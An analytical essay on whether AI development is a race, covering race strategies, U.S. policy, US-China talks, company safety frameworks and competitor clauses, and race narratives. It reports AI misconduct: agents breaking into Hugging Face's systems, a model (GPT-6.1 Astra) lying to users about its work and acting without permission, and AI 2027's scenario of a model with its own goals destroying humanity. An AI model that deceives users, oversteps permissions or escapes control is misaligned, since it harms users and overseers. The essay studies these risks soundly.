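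Four months later, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build more powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer a share of the benefits to every country that supported it. More and more countries would join, until the remaining adversaries were better off giving up the competition. At best, Amodei wrote, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant. He called the strategy his current guess. In that part of the essay, he wanted a lead in order to prevent authoritarian domination, whereas Aschenbrenner also wanted time for safety work.

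### The race becomes American policy

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Two months later DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, which Donald Trump called a wake-up call for American industry. The United States had restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and some people concluded that the controls had failed, but Amodei thought they mattered more than ever. He wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, and that better models would soon need millions of chips. If China couldn't get those chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have the most advanced models, at least for a time.

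At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration, though China did. In its response to the summit, Anthropic also listed as its first concern that democratic societies should lead in AI, but its second was that international talks should address AI's security risks more fully.

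Vance had kept the first three premises and dropped the other two. In May the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead so that it could slow down at the critical moment, while Vance saw the competition as a reason to doubt that it could slow down.

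The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, is titled *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump on the same policy: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The plan promised to remove regulations that hindered AI development, but it also recommended research on interpretability and on controlling AI, and testing frontier models for national security risks. It did not specify conditions under which the country should slow down.

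Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, called the premise of a single finish line misleading in his essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He thought that the United States and China were not on the same path. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing that democracies should stay ahead, likewise warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. If there is no finish line, the leader has to defend its position indefinitely and always has a reason not to give up any of its lead yet.

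The government has not always behaved as if it were in such a race. As Rendall and colleagues point out, it repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner suggested that a country might have to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its AI was safe, which he called "cashing in" part of its lead. A country that started two months ahead would end the delay four months behind, while one that started two years ahead would still lead by 18 months. Once China saw that it would lose, the United States would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

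He took the nuclear nonproliferation regime as his precedent and said American power had made it possible. But the nonproliferation treaty dates from 1968, when five countries already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union helped write it, so the treaty is at least as good a precedent for an agreement between rivals.

In its public-information case, the 2013 model supports the fourth premise, but greater enmity can cancel the benefit of a longer lead. If the leader doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 by methods that also raise enmity from 0.5 to 1, its highest safety level stays at 0.4. Cutting off a rival's chips while building military superiority could plausibly have this effect.

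In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and said the United States could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, it would have to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centers, and prevent them from training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It argued that in a close race, companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

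Anthropic also offered evidence that it matters who leads. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But the Chinese labs were behind, and in the 2013 model the laggard takes fewer precautions than the leader regardless of its character. The figures therefore don't show how the same labs would behave if they were ahead.

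A long lead also has to belong to someone who can use it. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei. A company two years ahead of China but two months ahead of its nearest American rival would lose its place if it stopped for six months. The American companies would have to stop together, and their government would probably have to make them. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore needs the kind of regulation that Vance argued against in Paris.

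The government would also have to care enough about the danger to act. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed it would, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. Even a willing government might misjudge its lead or lose it overnight to theft. Nobody knows whether a lead of six months or two years would be enough.

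### Do the premises favor cooperation?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepted the main premises of the case for racing and argued that they lead to the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this, China would have to regard an American project as a threat to its survival, because the project could make China's nuclear deterrent useless. China might well attack the data centers or chip factories before the Americans finished.

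The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but that would be very hard with a project so large. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but that requires a close race, in which the United States would not have the long lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work. Better security against spies could stop China from keeping up by stealing the technology, but that would give it more reason to attack.

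The same premises make people more likely to lose control of the AI. A country gets a decisive advantage only if its AI improves too fast for anyone else to keep up, and its methods of control are most likely to fail at that speed. Finally, the few people who controlled such an AI would also have a decisive advantage over their own country. A democracy that won the race could therefore stop being a democracy, which is a serious problem for the third premise.

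Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country therefore does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Even imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

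These numbers are only an illustration, and another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If building first removes the danger from China, the United States will hold back only when it is more than 90% sure that China will too. Governments could therefore need very little trust or a great deal, depending on how dangerous they think superintelligence is.

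Inspection seems to have a reasonable chance of working at present. Katzke and Futerman noted that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which satellites can see. Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying also see its military secrets. They thought this would be less of a problem with superintelligence, because inspectors could focus on the largest projects and leave ordinary AI alone. They conceded that inspection would become harder if developers learned to train such a system across many smaller sites or with much less computing power.

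Aschenbrenner's point about cheating remains the best objection. Inspectors have to discover a violation while there is still time to respond, just as the firms in *Racing to Ruin* could safely stop only if news traveled quickly. Inspectors probably can do this if the decisive stage requires a year of construction, but they may not if a country can reach that stage by running better software in data centers it already has.

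Other critics doubt that China would comply. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argued that American courts would enforce an agreement at home while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed it in China. Because China is behind, it would gain by speeding up while everyone else slowed down. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that the party sought "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies rather than coexistence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty and admits that it would give up the American lead, but considers racing more dangerous.

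### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a third course. They thought a government that tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on its data centers. Since every government would know this, none would try. They named the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and wanted governments to make it more stable, for example by building data centers far from cities.

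This plan does not require trust or a treaty. It makes a long lead dangerous for the leader, because rivals have the most reason to attack when they are about to lose for good. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not expect fear of a catastrophe to be enough, writing that if officials had to choose between losing and risking everyone's death, "some might take that gamble".

Rendall and colleagues doubted that cyberattacks could stop a project, and found it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless. But they thought a government might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way, as the United States had risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

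The threat also requires a line that everyone can recognize. A missile launch is unmistakable, but when a company trains a somewhat better model every few months, no single model clearly marks the start of a bid for world domination. Rivals could attack too late, or attack a project that posed no such danger. Deterrence also does nothing to make developers more careful while they remain below the line.

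### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, dramatizes the choice. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and signed the right-to-warn letter, with co-authors including Scott Alexander. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain is a few months ahead of China when it finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, has goals of its own. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to continue.

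In one ending, the committee carries on because China is so close, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. The government gives OpenBrain control of other American companies' computing power so that it can slow down without losing its lead to them. OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee and reaches a deal with China.

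China never pauses in either ending of *AI 2027*. Vance, who said he had read the scenario, feared this, yet the Americans in the story still do better by slowing down. That result depends on assumptions about how long their lead lasts and how quickly researchers solve the alignment problem. Kokotajlo explained in *AI 2027* that he and his colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Even the slowdown ending leaves a small committee with enormous power, which is the third danger *The Manhattan Trap* describes.

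In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan that it did recommend. In it, the United States and China agree to limits that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies in several countries would meanwhile develop AI slowly and openly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The individual authors gave the plan only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and they estimated a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reported these figures and objected that the scenario assumes the political change it needs. This criticism is fair, but the plan to win first and bargain afterward also assumes a great deal about how both governments would behave.

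### The talks of 2026

In June 2026 the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the United States and China. Anthropic had just argued in a paper that safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large lead. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai described the paper as a call for measures to slow China's AI development. Measures that Americans see as preparation for talks can look like containment to people in China.

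The two governments began talking anyway. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

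The talks are weak evidence against the view that a long lead must come first, because they began when the American lead was far short of 12 months by most estimates. Both countries have reason to prevent an accident or a misunderstanding, whoever is ahead. But neither has announced any limit on how fast its companies develop AI, which is the concession Aschenbrenner thought a close rival would never make.

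The most specific commitment came from U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks.

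## Do competing companies cut safety?

People who warn about a race and people who argue for winning it both assume that a developer takes fewer precautions when it has close rivals. If they are right, such a company should test its models for less time, weaken its own rules or release models sooner than it would without those rivals. Fast progress alone is not evidence of this, because a company can work quickly and still finish its tests. If a company kept or added a costly safeguard while competitors were close behind, that would be evidence against the race framing.

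A company can make the same cuts for reasons other than competition. Its managers may be in a hurry to earn revenue or meet a launch date. It may want to save the staff time and computing power that tests use, as even a monopolist would. Or it may not believe a model is dangerous enough to need the test.

### Days instead of months

On April 11, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced its safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models and that the tests had become less thorough, according to the summary in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* noted that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that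 some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time on a fixed set of questions, but it helps less with the kind of problem that took GPT-4's testers two months to find. METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, also wrote that it had tested OpenAI's next major model, o3, in a relatively short time.

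The *Financial Times* linked the shorter tests to competitive pressure, and City AM named Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors. The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat supports this, because OpenAI tested GPT-4 when no other company had released anything as capable. But by 2025 OpenAI was also releasing models more often, with smaller improvements each time, and had lost senior safety staff such as Jan Leike. Either change could have shortened the tests. The testers knew how much time they had but may not have known all of their managers' reasons.

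### Models released before their safety documents

Developers usually release a major model with a model card or system card, which describes what the model can do and how they tested its safety. In 2025, three companies released prominent models without one.

| Model | Release | Safety document | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Short model card about three weeks later | Google called the release experimental and said it had tested the model |
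| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No system card | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | Model card dated August 20 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

Google's explanation was weak, because within a week it had opened the "experimental" model to free users of its Gemini app. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was honoring them.

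OpenAI had a better argument, since it already had stronger reasoning models than GPT-4.1. It later published some of GPT-4.1's safety results online. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for the missing document. Dan Hendrycks, an xAI adviser, replied that the company had evaluated Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results until six weeks after the launch.

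The late documents show that Google and xAI were unwilling to hold a launch until outsiders could read about their tests, but they do not prove that either company skipped tests. Neither company said that a rival was the reason for the delays, and a company with no rivals might also publish its documents late.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute, which also organized the 2023 pause letter, gathered evidence up to June 3 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in their own areas of expertise, and the institute averaged the grades.

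| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

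The last column covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival, along with research on the problem. The reviewers thought that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy for controlling such AI.

Four companies' overall grades fell between the two editions, and only Meta's rose. But the institute also added indicators on military use and responses to safety incidents, a new reviewer joined the panel, and xAI stopped answering the survey. A lower grade therefore doesn't necessarily mean a company dropped a safeguard.

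The companies with the best grades also build the most capable models. This is consistent with the 2013 model, in which laggards take fewer precautions than leaders, but leaders also have more money for safety work and attract more scrutiny. Since every company in the index has competitors, the grades can't show how much difference competition makes.

The reviewers found that no company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model would help people do harm. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". No other company said how its outside testing was timed relative to internal use, so others may have done the same. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it relied mostly on what companies chose to publish and could not independently verify their claims.

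### Rules that depend on rivals

A competitor clause lets a company relax its safety requirements if a rival proceeds without comparable safeguards. Such clauses are more direct evidence than a missing document, because the company itself makes its precautions depend on its competitors.

OpenAI added one on April 15, 2025, four days after the *Financial Times* report. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a "Critical" model could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

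The clause applies if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that capability, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

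OpenAI wrote that it included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The framework itself covers a rival that develops a dangerous system, even without releasing it, but the shorter announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that releases one.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that experts disagreed about the new framework. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was among the clause's critics. OpenAI had also dropped an earlier rule against releasing models above "medium" risk. This change was smaller than it sounds, because the rule in *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, and OpenAI still required safeguards strong enough to reduce that risk.

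Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had similar provisions.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals do | One passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Others do not adopt similar protections | One develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| What the company may do | Lower its required safeguards | Decide not to adopt its own framework's measures | Lower its safeguards for that capability |
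| Conditions | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the U.S. government to regulate | None specified | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully more risk and stay safer than the rival |

Google DeepMind's provision is the loosest of the three. Anthropic's became broader over time. Its 2023 policy allowed a major loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. By 2024, any careless developer close to a danger threshold could be enough to justify loosening. The 2026 policy went further and dropped the commitment to pause. TIME reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It would therefore have no such obligation if it weren't ahead.

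Under its original framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that later changes had effectively voided this commitment, and that Meta had also retreated from its promise to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's report as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

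If every developer had OpenAI's clause and obeyed it, standards could not keep falling, because each company would have to stay above its least careful rival. But a single developer without rules could lead all the others to lower their standards almost to its own level. This is a realistic worry because four of the nine companies in the index have not published a safety framework.

The condition about overall risk also has a weakness. Suppose one company's careless model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe, and four other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each of the four can reasonably say its contribution is small, but together they have raised the risk to about 12%.

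No company is known to have used its competitor clause, and OpenAI would have been obliged to say so if it had. But rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions in ways the clause doesn't cover. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless rival could therefore make a safeguard seem less worthwhile without OpenAI invoking the clause. The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

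### Safeguards that companies added

Companies now do much more safety work than they did when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and the leading ones have published safety frameworks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that safety benchmarks had expanded, more organizations had adopted policies on responsible AI, and more countries had set up safety institutes. It also found that this progress was uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

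Some of the growth comes from legislation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how it would meet new requirements in California and the European Union. It went further in November, when it announced that outside organizations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

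This growth rules out the crudest version of the race framing, in which competition reduces safety work to nothing. It is weaker evidence against the 2013 model, which concerns the chance that the winner's AI will cause a disaster. A company may double its testing and still take a greater risk if its models become dangerous faster than its tests improve.

OpenAI's decisions in the summer and fall of 2026 are stronger evidence against the race framing. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that their proposals depended on several companies and countries stopping together, and that no company had committed to move first. Two months later, OpenAI slowed down on its own.

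OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and early tests suggested that Astra might be able to carry out exceptionally dangerous cyberattacks. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

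For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to deploy. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. A company in a race would be expected to avoid such delays and extra computing.

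However, OpenAI accepted them only after a serious incident. It admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. In April 2025, it had also expected to update its framework before it had any Critical model. But when OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1, 2026, its *Path to Astra* still cited the April 2025 update.

The clearest case of restraint came on September 28, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help and at writing. But Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had become worse in two other ways. It was more often dishonest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside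 tools even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

Jain said development had to be safe both inside the company and when a model reached users, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. On the same day, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers early guidelines for this documentation and says the company was still working on a full framework.

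OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shows that competition doesn't always force a company to release a model that fails its tests. The cancellation probably set OpenAI back less than abandoning a whole generation of models would have. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before it announced the cancellation. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) called this pace "breakneck speed". OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

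An agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. That reason would be weaker for a danger that customers couldn't see, such as a small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, OpenAI says its stricter requirements continue to slow its releases. The claim is plausible after the events of the summer, but outsiders don't know when the company would otherwise have released its models.

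### Races in a role-playing game

Researchers can't observe how OpenAI would have developed without competition from Google, but a simulation could in principle make that kind of comparison. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, teams represent governments and technology companies that are all trying to develop very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

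The standard game has two government teams and two company teams. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and decides how to divide its research effort, without knowing the others' choices for that turn. Teams can keep some actions secret. A facilitator works out the consequences, and a dice roll usually helps determine whether the most advanced AI is safe. At least 39 of the sessions included players with expert knowledge of AI, and groups from AI companies took part in four.

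The company teams generally raced each other. They emphasized safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority in their own decisions. When all research was public, a race between companies almost always developed, much as Bostrom had feared openness would cause. Cooperation usually required governments to step in, and teams often broke their agreements in secret.

The gap between what teams told governments and what they did suggests that competition may have played a part, because the players had no real shareholders or salaries to protect. But the game can't establish that competition caused the gap. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game around a race, with companies pulling ahead unless governments acted, and they did not compare sessions with and without a rival company. Players may also take risks in a game that they would avoid if the disaster were real.

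The findings are best treated as informed impressions because they rest largely on the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled out a standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. A fourth co-author, who had not run any of these games, organized a structured discussion to reduce bias, but the facilitators had already been exchanging ideas for years.

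### Rivalry or another motive?

OpenAI's April 2025 framework reflects more than one motive. The competitor clause explicitly makes safeguards depend on what rivals do. But OpenAI also removed persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the risks the framework covers, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and often needed solutions from society as a whole. Critics may reasonably disagree with that judgment about the risk, but a company without competitors could have made it too.

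The distinction is harder to draw for shortened tests. Competition may cause the haste, and it can also make managers more willing to believe a test is unnecessary. Even when a company sincerely explains that "this is not a frontier model", pressure from rivals may therefore have contributed.

The case for a race to the bottom is strongest for promises to pause. Anthropic cited less careful developers when it dropped its commitment, and the competitor clauses rest on the same reasoning. For testing, the *Financial Times* report makes it likely that competition played a part, but the late safety documents add little evidence. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show that a company can resist the pressure, at least after a serious incident or when a model's faults are obvious. OpenAI does not expect such decisions to be enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective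 action by developers, combined with government measures that "shift incentives".

Records of release decisions would be better evidence, especially if they showed a manager shortening a test soon after a rival announced a model. Companies rarely publish such records. The outside organizations now working at OpenAI may be able to learn more, since the protocol for their assessments provides for discussions with employees. They could ask who decided how long each test should last, and why.

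## Did warnings about a race help to start one?

Critics have argued that calling AI development a race persuades governments and companies to treat it as one. Critics have also argued that writing about the dangers of superintelligence convinced some readers that they should build it first. These claims need separate evidence, because Bostrom's book could alarm people who gave little thought to races, and politicians can talk about winning a race without believing in superintelligence.

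### Race talk and actual races

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge considered the dangers of both a real AI race and talk of one. They finished the paper in November 2017, four months after China published its plan to lead the world in AI. They argued that a real race encourages developers to cut corners on safety and governance and raises the risk of conflict between states. Talk of a race can do harm before anyone is racing, because people who see each other as opponents are less willing to cooperate and may start to compete in earnest.

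Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that talk of a race reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states were announcing ambitious goals. They wanted researchers to find other ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. The American missile program of the late 1950s shows that talk of a race can help to start one, since the United States hurried to close a gap that did not exist.

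It is harder to show that warnings helped start a race in AI, because talk of a race and the competition itself grew at the same time. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines that cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". It also said that a race already existed in practice. If so, an observer in 2019 could no longer tell how much of the harm came from the narrative.

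Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer version of his argument. He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that Chinese writers mostly did not describe AI as a race. He also argued that many people who told the story in the West stood to gain from it through investment or looser regulation, and that the race to AGI that did exist was mainly between American companies.

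Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a later study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, gives some of the evidence about China. The Chinese government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread applications through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted attempt to centralize computing power, as a national AGI project would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

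This is good evidence that China had no public crash program. It is weaker evidence about what Chinese companies want, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. Their smaller budgets partly reflect a shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls made worse. A company can also be a close competitor even if its government has no plan to dominate the world.

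Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story dangerous because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rendall and colleagues agree that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. Rendall's co-authors Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum had earlier argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A country that accounts for this effect may find that racing is against its interests, even if racing looked better when it assumed the opponent's behavior was fixed.

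There is a little direct evidence of the effect. The researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it matches the mechanism Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed.

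Transformer also recounts a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". If the report is right, Altman was using a warning about a race to argue for funding one, six years before he listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among OpenAI's worries.

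### Is "race" the right word?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned whether developers who fear AI have any selfish reason to race. *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) started with an ordinary arms race in which each player can build weapons or pass. A player loses 1 by building, but takes 10 from the other player if the other passes. So building is the better choice whatever the other player does.

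Grace then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and each player loses 10. The average results are below, with A's first.

| | B passes | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt. With the same payoffs, the game is an ordinary arms race if the chance of destruction is below 45%. Above 90%, not building is better even if the other player builds, because the other player will probably destroy everything anyway and joining in only adds the cost of building. A person who expects AI to kill everyone therefore can't justify building it on the grounds that a rival will.

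Few developers are that pessimistic, so Grace also tried a milder case in a spreadsheet. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Two developers divide their effort between speed and safety, and one puts everything into speed. If the other works only on safety, its chance of winning falls from 50% to zero. That is still its best choice in the model, provided that half the benefit of its safety work carries over to its rival, because it values a fairly safe victory by the rival more than an even chance of winning with unsafe AI itself.

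Grace thought these models probably weren't very good, and the result depends heavily on the rival using safety research done by others. But the 2013 model leaves out this possibility, because it assumes that a team's precautions protect only its own AI. Grace seems right to conclude, more modestly, that it is far from obvious whether a developer should speed up or slow down.

The usual answer is that the companies plainly are racing, and say so. A later post, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), compared them to cities that are each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before an enemy gets one. A city cannot learn from the others' haste whether its own horse holds treasure or soldiers. Likewise, the fact that companies are racing does not show that racing is wise. People who think it does may excuse risks to everybody else, and may give up on persuading rivals to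 stop because they assume that the rivals' incentives are fixed.

Scott Alexander objected to the word "race" in his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He asked who had won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Some inventors and founders got rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. He thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has a slightly worse version.

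Knowledge about AI also spreads quickly. Lawfare published a similar criticism, noting that rivals rapidly copy what a leader discovers.

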